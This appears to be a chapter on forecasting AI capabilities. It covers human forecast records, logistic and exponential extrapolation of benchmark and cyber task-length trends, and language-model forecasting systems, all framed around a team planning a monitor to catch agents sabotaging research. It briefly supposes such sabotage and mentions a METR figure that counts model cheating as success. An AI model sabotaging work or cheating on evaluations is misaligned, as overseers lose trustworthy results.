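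|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A difference of this size can change a decision. The monitoring team would build its monitor at any probability above 20%, so it would start work if the forecast were 24.6% but not if it were 9.7%.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply sceptical of new technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

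*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking who is accurate on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to decide whose longer-range forecasts deserve more weight. The tournament has so far been little help with that decision, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

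### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest about where AI would be by the end of the year. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. RE-Bench is a set of machine learning research problems, scored so that a human expert gets 1. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems.

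| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts are much better than the ones for 2022, but some respondents had less of the year's progress left to predict because they answered after OpenAI announced results for its model o3. Those results, which came out while the survey was open, raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7%. The RE-Bench outcome is uncertain because it covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems and leaves out two of the strongest models of the time.

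The reasons people gave for some of their answers help explain the misses. On Cybench, some respondents ignored the trend and based their forecasts on how hard the tasks were. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, people reasoned that companies were training models specifically for this benchmark, and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Both arguments seem sound, and Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that the score stopped at 81%. People probably expected higher scores too soon, since Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% on Vals AI's leaderboard by September 2026.

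Respondents did less well on the survey's other questions. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. A model could earn the high rating by inventing new threats or by giving real help to people with only basic training. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle with the first, but respondents underestimated how soon a model would do the second. A safety team would have wanted warning of that change in risk more than of a FrontierMath score.

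### Forecasts for 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

In November and December 2025, LEAP forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey, so AI had reached the 2030 figure about five years early.

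The test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post. The median expert's forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, so it was too low by only about three. The reader added that earlier models had already solved three different problems between them, although none had solved more than one.

In April and May 2026, LEAP forecast METR's time horizon at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The best model then had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That result already exceeded the public's median forecast, and the increase from 1.5 hours was more than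 four-fifths of what the experts expected by the end of the year.

Forecasts for 2026 can't be fully scored until the year is over, but Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 people in the survey for 2025, has already revised hers. In January she predicted that METR's longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains why she then thought 24 hours was much too low. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

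She may be right, but METR's later estimates for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol have not confirmed it. METR has too few long tasks to tell a 30-hour horizon from a 100-hour one with any confidence, so it may never be possible to score her January forecast fairly.

### Whether the errors share a direction

Steinhardt's first year, the 2022 tournament, the survey for 2025 and LEAP's LiveCodeBench Pro question give 14 results. AI did better than people expected in 12 of them, all except SWE-bench Verified and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. For two of the 12, RE-Bench and FrontierMath, the forecasts were so close that they hardly count as errors.

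The 14 results are not independent. MATH and MMLU account for four of them. One new language model can raise scores on mathematics, coding and exam questions at once, so a forecaster who underestimates that model will be wrong on all three. Some people took part in more than one exercise, and at least one participant in the 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to guess too low.

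The superforecasters' record on the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament looks much worse if the outcomes were independent. In that case, if their probabilities were correct, the chance of all four happening was 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, so the superforecasters must have been badly wrong. But if the outcomes shared one cause, so that any advance big enough to win Olympiad gold would also bring the three benchmark scores, the chance of all four was the chance of the gold medal, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That is still a poor result for the superforecasters, though it could be bad luck.

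It seems fairer to count each forecasting exercise as roughly one observation of how fast AI was improving compared with expectations, which gives four observations. Forecasts were clearly too low in three of them and about right on most benchmarks in the survey for 2025.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed a larger sample of 69 resolved questions, from a set that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Metaculus forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, Prieto found no bias in either direction. He doubts that some of the questions are very informative about AI progress, since one concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

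Prieto also compared Metaculus's accuracy on these AI questions with its accuracy on all its questions about quantities. He used a logarithmic score. Higher is better, and a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely gets zero. Metaculus averaged 0.70 on the AI questions and 2.17 overall, even though the AI questions carried prize money. Either the AI questions were harder or they attracted less careful forecasts. A machine might therefore do better than people did on AI questions without being especially good at forecasting.

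### What one robustness benchmark can show

AI did worse than forecast on only one of Steinhardt's four benchmarks, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was also the only one related to safety. Steinhardt found this "somewhat worrying" because it suggested that capabilities were improving quickly and safety slowly. If that were a general pattern, the monitoring team would expect dangerous capabilities to arrive later than they do and defences to arrive earlier, and both mistakes would lead it to put off building its own monitor.

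One result from a single year can't establish such a pattern, and Steinhardt's second review scored only MATH and MMLU. The score was 3.8 points below the forecast, within the range that forecasters considered plausible. It could also have fallen short just because few people were working on the problem that year.

The benchmark is also only distantly related to the team's problem, which is whether a monitor will notice an agent sabotaging a research project. To find out whether people overestimate progress in safety, someone would have to collect forecasts on a dozen or more safety benchmarks and score them over several years.

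### A reason to try machines

People's forecasts have erred in a consistent direction, so a machine forecaster might improve on them. A machine can look up how every earlier benchmark developed, and it has no professional reputation to protect. The 2022 tournament is also somewhat encouraging, because its individual participants failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. However, the program did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about things that change slowly.

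None of this shows that machines forecast AI benchmarks better than people do. Scores on MATH had gone from 6.9% in August 2021 to about 7% just before Minerva, so a trend line would have predicted roughly 7% for June 2022. The human forecast of 12.7% was poor, but it was closer to the actual result of 50.3%. A language model may also underestimate AI, because it learned from text by people who did, and its knowledge of the field may be a year old.

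A machine forecaster also needs to do more than predict higher scores than people do, since the team could do that by adding a few points to every human forecast. Such a correction based on the 2022 errors would have made the 2025 forecasts worse on RE-Bench, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified.

A fair test would give people and machines the same AI questions on the same day, with enough variety that one new model could not settle most of them. Comparisons on general questions are a poor substitute. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew its conclusion from a test whose questions are mostly not about AI. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the AI results that later occurred about a 10% chance, and a machine that matched them on AI questions might have done the same.

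## Extrapolating benchmark scores with statistical models

The simplest machine forecaster is a curve fitted to past scores and extended into the future. It takes almost no computation, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But it assumes the old trend will continue, and several AI trends sped up in 2025.

### Fitting the curve

A benchmark score can't rise in a straight line for long, because it has to stop at 100%. Scores tend to rise slowly while models fail almost every task, quickly in the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest tasks are left. The *logistic function* has this S shape:

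score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

The input x could be a model's release date. The number a determines how steep the curve is, and b determines where it sits. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(score / (1 − score)) = ax + b

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of the score. It is 0 when the score is 50%, negative below that and positive above. The log-odds rise by the same amount for each unit of x, so the S-curve becomes a straight line that is easy to extend.

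The forecaster first chooses the input, which can be the release date, the amount of computation used in training, or a measure of the model's general capability. Companies seldom publish training computation any more, but the release date is always known. The forecaster then selects the *frontier* models, those that scored at least as well as every earlier model, because a safety team usually wants to know what the best model will do. The last steps are to fit a and b to these models' scores, extend the curve to the date in question, and add an interval to show the uncertainty.

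A small example uses data from Pimpale and colleagues, who ran 17 models on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified or on similar tests with one simple agent. GPT-4 Turbo, which they date to 6 November 2023, solved 17.1% of the coding problems. OpenAI's o1, from 17 December 2024, solved 34.2%. The log-odds of these scores are −1.579 and −0.654, a rise of 0.925 in 407 days. From o1's release to 1 January 2026 is another 380 days, which at the same rate adds 0.864. The log-odds on that date are then −0.654 + 0.864 = 0.210, and

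score = 1 / (1 + e^−0.210) = 0.55

The forecast for January 2026 is therefore 55%. The same curve reaches 90% in May 2028.

Two models are far too few for a reliable forecast, because the result depends heavily on which two are used. If the earlier model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.9% in June 2024, the forecast falls slightly to 52%. If it is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which solved 20.6%, the forecast rises to 79%. A proper fit uses all the frontier models and finds the values of a and b that bring the curve closest to their scores.

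Forecasters can calculate the interval by *bootstrapping*, which means repeating the fit many times on random samples of the same models, where a given model may appear more than once or not at all. Pimpale and colleagues used 10,000 samples and took the middle 95% of the resulting dates as their 95% interval. These intervals extend further after the central estimate than before it, because a slightly flatter curve can take years longer to reach a high score.

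The forecaster also has to choose the highest possible score. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 90%, to allow for faulty problems, barely changes the example's forecast for January 2026, which becomes 54%, but the curve then never reaches 90%. The choice of ceiling matters much more near the top of the range than in the middle. On RE-Bench, where a human expert scores 1 and a model can score higher, Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling at 1.67, while Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the average maximum at 1.82.

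### Six methods and a backtest

Pimpale and colleagues compared one-step and two-step methods for predicting a benchmark score from a model's release date or training computation. One-step methods use an S-curve to predict the score directly from either input. Two-step methods use a straight line to predict a measure of general capability from the input, then an S-curve to predict the score from that measure. With two inputs and two capability measures, there are two one-step methods and four two-step methods.

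Developers often train a small model on more data than would be efficient, so that it is cheaper to run. Pimpale and colleagues therefore replaced the figure for each model's training computation with the least computation that could have produced an equally good model.

One of the capability measures, PC-1, is a weighted combination of a model's scores on several benchmarks, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Earlier research found that this one number accounts for about 80% of the variation in scores. The other measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. The Elo system turns many of these comparisons into a single number for each model. Elo ratings have no upper limit, but they are meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, which changes as new models are added.

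The second step does not change the shape of the forecast. If Elo rises linearly with the date, and the log-odds of the score rise linearly with Elo, then the log-odds also rise linearly with the date. The advantage of using two steps is that each can be fitted to different data. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the line to frontier models only but the S-curve to every model, because they assumed that the relationship between general capability and score is the same for weak and strong models.

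The backtest used 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The models were split by release date into four groups. Each method predicted the second group after being fitted to the first, the third after being fitted to the first two, and the fourth after being fitted to the first three. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models. This is a kind of average error that gives extra weight to large misses, and a value of 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

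| Route to the benchmark score | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Predicting PC-1 from release date, and then benchmark scores from PC-1, worked best. But calculating PC-1 requires scores on a common set of benchmarks, which many frontier models lack. Nearly all of them have an Elo rating, so Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, which predicts Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo.

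The backtest only weakly supports a forecast a year ahead. Some test periods were only two months long, and each contained few frontier models. The 38 models did not include the leading proprietary ones, and none of the six benchmarks tested agents. With so little data, the difference between 0.095 and 0.119 could easily be due to chance.

### Forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on the agent benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and Cybench. They made separate forecasts for two levels of *elicitation*, the effort people put into getting the best performance from a model.

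The low-elicitation scores came from an agent with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The high-elicitation scores also included the best results on public leaderboards, from agents that other groups had often designed for the particular benchmark. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one.

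The fairest check on the low forecast is the benchmark's "Bash Only" ranking. According to SWE-bench's description, this ranking runs every model in the same minimal agent with only a command line, while the full leaderboard accepts any system. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 first in the Bash Only ranking, at 76.8%. That model was available at the end of 2025. The other outcomes in the table are the ones Epoch AI used to settle the AI Digest survey.

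| Benchmark and elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, low | 54% | 76.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, high | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, low | 0.73 | 1.13 |

Only the high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was within 10 points of the outcome. The low forecast was too low by 23 points and the Cybench forecast by 16. People who answered the AI Digest survey at about the same time did about as well as the high-elicitation curves and much better than the curve for RE-Bench.

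The last two comparisons are less exact than the first. Developers do not always run all of Cybench, and Anthropic left out three of the 40 tasks when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even if the 82% came from only 35 tasks and the model would have failed the other five, it would have scored 72% on the full set, still above the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that the simple agent would score 55% on Cybench. This forecast is harder to check because Cybench results come from different subsets of the tasks and different numbers of attempts.

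The RE-Bench forecast used METR's scores for eight models, and METR had put little effort into elicitation. Some of the gap between the forecast and the outcome may therefore be due to a better agent. It may also be due to the outcome leaving out two of the problems.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores on SWE-bench Verified would reach 90%. With high elicitation, they estimated March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. An unofficial leaderboard dated April 2026 lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%, so if that figure is right, the forecast was very good. With the simple agent, they expected 90% in January 2028. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on Vals AI's leaderboard in September 2026 with essentially the same minimal agent as the Bash Only ranking, so the simple-agent forecast was at least 16 months too late, unless memorization inflated the score.

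The forecast for RE-Bench was a score of 1 around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The score actually reached 1 by the end of 2025, which was inside the interval, but a range of nearly eight years is of little use for planning.

### Why the curves were too low

Most of the models behind these forecasts had improved through larger *pre-training*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Pimpale and colleagues had only two such reasoning models in their data, o1 and o1-mini. They warned that their forecasts, even those for high elicitation, might be too low because of the new method.

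Reasoning models also made it possible to raise a score by using more computation on each answer. In December 2025 results from SWE-rebench, a related coding benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B solved nearly twice as many problems when set to high reasoning effort. Many of the top Bash Only results, including the 76.8%, also used high reasoning effort. The agent in that test was as simple as the one in the forecast, but its model used much more computation. A question about a future score should therefore state a limit on tokens or cost, because otherwise a company could settle it by paying for a longer run.

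The difference between simple and elaborate agents also shrank. The forecasts implied a gap of 33 points on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, but Claude Opus 4.5's two scores, 76.8% and 80.9%, were about 4 points apart. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that the advantage of the best agents over simple ones peaked at almost 40% in late 2024. Pimpale and colleagues gathered their data near that peak, so their two curves extrapolated from an unusually large gap.

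This matters when the monitoring team chooses which curve to use. In early 2025, a team whose agents ran in a plain loop might reasonably have picked the low forecast and expected them to solve about half the problems a year later. In fact, a plain loop was enough to solve three-quarters.

### A revised trend and a late plan

AISI's estimates of hacking ability show the same problem over a shorter period. Like METR's time horizons, they give the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long those tasks take a human expert. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, using up to 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

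Task length has no upper limit, so AISI fits an exponential curve instead of an S-curve. If the length today is H and it doubles every d months, the length after t months is H × 2^(t/d).

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December, describes this figure as an upper bound and says the report should not be treated as a forecast. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate as 4.7 months. Some of the change may come from the choice of period. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while the chart in the December report goes back to early 2023.

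Suppose a safety team must strengthen its company's defences before agents can complete cyber tasks eight times as long as they can now. That increase is three doublings, which would take 24 months on the November estimate and about 14 on the February one. The defences take six months to build, so a team using the November estimate would start in month 18 and finish in month 24. If the February estimate is right, agents will reach that level about four months before the team starts, and the company will be exposed for about ten months.

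The team could catch the mistake early. After five months, task length should have grown by about 54% on the slower trend and 109% on the faster one. If it has already doubled, the team should bring the project forward. But the doubling might come from a single new model that is unusually good at cyber tasks, so the team would have to act on weak evidence or wait for another model and lose some of the time it gained.

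The interval around the trend would not have given enough warning of the results that followed. When AISI left out one model at a time, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that no single model had much influence on the estimate, but it doesn't test whether later models will follow the same curve. Bootstrapping has the same limitation because it reuses existing models. The next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both the 8-month and the 4.7-month trends. AISI does not know whether they are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

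The team can allow for this by planning with several doubling times and giving each a probability. If it gives equal weight to 8 months, 4.7 months and a faster trend of 3 months, the three doublings take 24, 14 or 9 months. A six-month project would have to start in month 3 to be ready in every case, or in month 8 to be ready in two of the three. The team can then weigh the downsides of starting early against those of being late. The probabilities are a matter of judgment because they can't be derived from a fitted curve.

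Release dates can also mislead, because a curve with one point per model launch would miss improvements between launches. For example, AISI later tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. It finished one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10.

### When a benchmark runs out

The faster models improve, the sooner they *saturate* a benchmark, scoring so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer show improvement. The web page *Cybench*, which summarises Anthropic's results, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 0.89 on a 35-task subset and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview a perfect 1.00. The log-odds of a perfect score are infinite, so a logistic curve never reaches it. Cybench also can't show whether one of the two models with perfect scores is far better at hacking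 than the other.

Measuring task length only delays saturation. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI says that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates would be too high to calculate a task length. The limit also makes the models look weaker than they are. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably still improve beyond that.

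The usual remedy is a harder benchmark, but a new benchmark has no past scores to fit a curve to. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could supply a first estimate. The model received a written description of a test, including the task type, data source, scoring method and prompting method, and had to predict the score, from 0 to 100, that GPT-4 or GPT-4o had achieved.

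Park and colleagues collected 2,290 descriptions and scores from research papers and removed dataset names and results from the descriptions. GPT-5 predicted the scores best, with an average error of 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 on results from 2025. Always guessing the average score would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0. Seven PhD students made 20 predictions each and were off by 19.6 points on average. GPT-5 did better on the same questions, though the researchers consider this group too small to compare GPT-5 with people in general.

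Some of the results might have been in GPT-5's training data, so Park and colleagues also tested it on 79 results from new papers that search engines had not yet indexed. Its average error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 when it could search for related work. With search, the error was 9.3 on the 23 predictions with a reported confidence above 50%. The similar errors on old and new papers suggest that GPT-5 was mostly not reproducing memorized scores.

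GPT-5 was better at ranking tests by difficulty than at predicting exact scores. When two subsets of the same benchmark differed only in content, it picked the harder one much more often than chance, especially when the actual difference was large. Its largest misses often involved tasks with several dependent steps, where it underestimated how errors build up. This is worrying for forecasts about agents, because a month-long project has many dependent steps. Its average error was slightly higher on safety benchmarks than in any other category, at 15.8 points, but there were only 63 safety benchmarks.

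This method estimates how well an existing model would do on a new test, and Park and colleagues tried it only for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. To forecast a score for a future date, the team would have to combine the estimate with a growth rate from an older benchmark. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and the errors would be large. In the SWE-bench example, the forecast for January 2026 is 55%, but moving o1's score of 34.2% up or down by 14.8 points and keeping the same growth rate gives forecasts between 36% and 70%. A few real test runs would give the team a better starting point. Predicting scores from a written description is more useful before the benchmark exists, when the team is deciding which of several possible tests is worth building.

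### From a score to a dangerous capability

Even a correct forecast of a model's score doesn't establish whether the model is dangerous. For example, at the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro's RE-Bench score of 1.13 was above the human expert's score of 1, about a year earlier than the curve predicted. A team that had chosen a score of 1 as its sign that AI could automate research would have had to act immediately. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model's total RE-Bench score was still "substantially below the alert threshold" for dangerous research ability. An alert threshold is the point at which the company thinks a model might reach a dangerous level before its next assessment.

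RE-Bench problems are much neater than real research. Epoch AI points out that they give quick feedback and seldom require work on several things at once, while a real AI project can involve millions of lines of code. A score of 1.13 is compatible with the monitoring team's reviewers having years before agents overwhelm them, and also with agents already producing more than the reviewers can read.

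Google DeepMind's cyber results show how much a forecast can depend on the choice of test. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, but solved none of the 13 in a newer set end to end. A curve fitted to scores on the older set would suggest that the model was close to the limit of hacking skill, while scores on the newer set would give no slope to extrapolate. The model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the dangerous level.

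AISI's simulations are closer to real attacks than separate challenges are, but the networks are small, nobody defends them, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI is adding active defences to its tests. Until it has, the trend in its results is a better guide to how fast hacking ability is growing than to what an attacker could do to a well-defended company.

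Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years to connect scores with harm. Specialists estimated what each phase of an attack had cost and how much of it AI could automate. The company did not attempt a numerical estimate for the automation of AI research because there were no past cases to learn from. The monitoring team has the same difficulty judging how likely its reviewers are to be overwhelmed at a given score.

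## Building a language-model forecaster

Unlike a fitted curve, a language model can take account of a company's announcement or a change in METR's task suite, if it has recent evidence and some way of turning that evidence into a reliable probability. The monitoring team could give such a system the question it wrote earlier: will METR publish, by 31 January 2028, a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours for a model that customers could use by the end of 2027? If METR's results don't settle the question, a panel of three researchers decides.

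### An early attempt

Autocast was an early test of whether language models could answer questions from forecasting tournaments. Zou and colleagues collected 6,707 questions from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell, along with more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by date. They trained models on questions settled before May 2021 and tested them on later ones. For each question, a search program picked ten relevant articles published before the question closed, and the model used them to choose an answer.

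The best model answered 65% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human crowd's final forecast. The larger model did better than the smaller one only when they were given the articles. With articles, a model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 65.4% and one with 0.2 billion scored 62%, but without them the larger model scored 60%, slightly below the smaller one. Science and technology, the category that included AI, was the hardest for the models, although the crowd did about equally well in every category.

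Another version received one article a day and revised its forecast each time. Zou and colleagues trained it to match the average of that day's crowd forecast and the eventual outcome, so that it could learn how people respond to news. It was about as accurate as the first version but much better calibrated. Its calibration error was 17%, compared with 40% for the first version and 8% for the crowd.

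Today's systems use far more capable models, so Autocast's accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. But the basic method of searching dated news and turning it into a probability is still in use.

### Splitting the question and finding evidence

The system uses the question and its resolution criteria to produce smaller questions to research. For example, will customers have a model that can do 160-hour tasks? If so, will METR have tasks long enough to show it? If METR can't show it, will the panel still answer yes?

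Suppose the system gives a 60% chance that such a model exists. If it does, there is a 30% chance that METR publishes an estimate that counts, and a 70% chance that the panel answers yes if METR doesn't. Ignoring the small chance of a yes without such a model, the probability is

0.6 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.47

A system that overlooked the panel would forecast 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. Under the link assumed earlier between benchmark scores and overwhelmed reviewers, the team builds its monitor when the forecast is above 33%, so overlooking the panel would reverse its decision.

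Splitting questions seems to help on average. Bosse and colleagues found that it improved the Brier score on their machine-written questions from 0.141 to 0.132.

The system then turns the smaller questions into search queries and retrieves documents with their dates. It can write all the queries in advance, or it can read each set of results before choosing the next query, which is called *agentic search*. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) compared the two on ForecastBench, using a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Its Brier score was 0.123 without search, 0.117 with three queries written in advance and 0.114 with agentic search.

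*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. It reports results as a *Brier Index*, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where higher is better and always forecasting 50% earns 50. Search improved all eight models, by 3.4 points on average. In technology, health and culture, an archive of news and Wikipedia pages added between 1.7 and 3.5 points, and adding web search raised the total gain to between 4.0 and 6.3. These questions are often about whether an announced event, such as a model release, will happen on schedule, and the best evidence may be on a company's own website.

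But search also made forecasts worse on some questions. In one case that Wang and colleagues traced, several models gave more weight to a launch date circulating on social media than to a newer official statement. In another, a model applied one coin's production timeline to a different coin. A system could make a similar mistake on the METR question if it found only METR's highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which counts cheating as success, and concluded that AI had already passed the threshold.

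### From a base rate to a probability

A forecaster usually starts from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. For AI questions, the relevant history is often only a few years long. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and reaching 160 hours takes about 3.7 more doublings. AI would reach 160 hours in May 2027 if each doubling takes four months, or in April 2028, after the deadline, if each takes seven. It would miss the deadline if doublings take longer than about six months, so the system has to judge which part of a short record to extend.

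The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that language models may have an advantage over people on questions that require looking up a lot of data and establishing base rates. Forecasting novel, one-off events often takes more judgment. A question about a time horizon may require judgment as well as data, because a new training method could make the past trend a poor guide.

The system next combines the base rate with the evidence to produce a probability, and repeats this several times because separate runs can disagree widely. In an example from *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), five runs estimated the probability that the map website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. The average forecast was 57%, but one run gave 28% after finding that the site used fixed map images, which take years to update. The site did not display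 the name in time.

Averaging would still have been sensible, since nobody could have known in advance which run to trust. It reduces error when runs are wrong in different directions. Suppose two runs give an event probabilities of 30% and 70%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.49 and 0.09, which average 0.29, but the squared error of their average forecast, 50%, is 0.25. In Alur and colleagues' tests, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114. Taking the median worked equally well, and in a separate test most of the benefit came from the first five runs.

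Averaging runs can't remove an error they all share. Wang and colleagues describe a film whose opening sales were lower than all the published predictions. The search returned those predictions, and the models followed them. Similarly, if published forecasts underestimate AI, a forecaster that relies on them will too, however many times the team runs it.

Using another language model to combine the runs can produce worse forecasts than averaging them. When Alur and colleagues had a model pick the best of ten forecasts, it scored 0.119, worse than the simple average. A more elaborate supervisor, which searched for facts to resolve disagreements between the runs and replaced the average only when it reported high confidence, scored 0.1125. But Murphy's version of this approach did worse than averaging in preliminary tests, so the team should probably start with the average.

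### Recalibrating the result

Language models often stay too close to 50%, or stop short of near-certainty without a good reason. Asked whether a 14-year-old swimming record would last another month, OpenAI's o3 lowered its estimate from 98% to 97% to allow for small risks, such as someone breaking the record in a time trial, Alur and colleagues report. *Recalibration* takes such a probability p and produces a corrected one, p′. A common method is *Platt scaling*:

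p′ = sigmoid(a × logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) is the log-odds of p, as in the curves fitted to benchmark scores, and the sigmoid function turns log-odds back into a probability. An a above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and an a between 0 and 1 moves them towards 50%. A positive b raises every forecast, and a negative b lowers them all.

Suppose a = 1.5 and b = 0. A forecast of 0.80 has log-odds of ln(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.386. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 2.079, and the sigmoid of that is about 0.89. The same correction turns 0.20 into 0.11 and leaves 0.50 unchanged.

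The team fits a and b to the system's forecasts on settled questions by minimising the average penalty, which is −ln(p′) for an event that happened and −ln(1 − p′) for one that didn't. This is a logistic regression with the log-odds of the forecast as its only input. If events given 80% happen 89% of the time and events given 20% happen 11% of the time, a will be close to 1.5 and b close to 0. If events happen more often than forecast at every level, b will be positive. The team should then check the correction on settled questions that were not used in the fit.

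Alur and colleagues followed earlier research in fixing the correction's parameters, *a* at √3 and *b* at 0, which improved their Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Learning the correction from other questions in the same benchmark gave 0.1071, but learning it from a different question set gave only 0.1104. A correction may stop being useful when the model changes. Murphy found no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among newer models, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5's calibration error was almost twice GPT-6 Astra's, although the two were about equally accurate.

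The standard correction could be harmful on AI questions. With a = √3 and b = 0, it lowers a forecast of 30% to 19%. If the forecast is for the capability itself, that is just below the 20% at which the team would build its monitor. If the system already underestimates AI progress, as people usually have, lowering the forecast makes the error worse. A positive b would help, but estimating it requires many resolved AI questions, and their outcomes are often not independent.

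### Updating when news arrives

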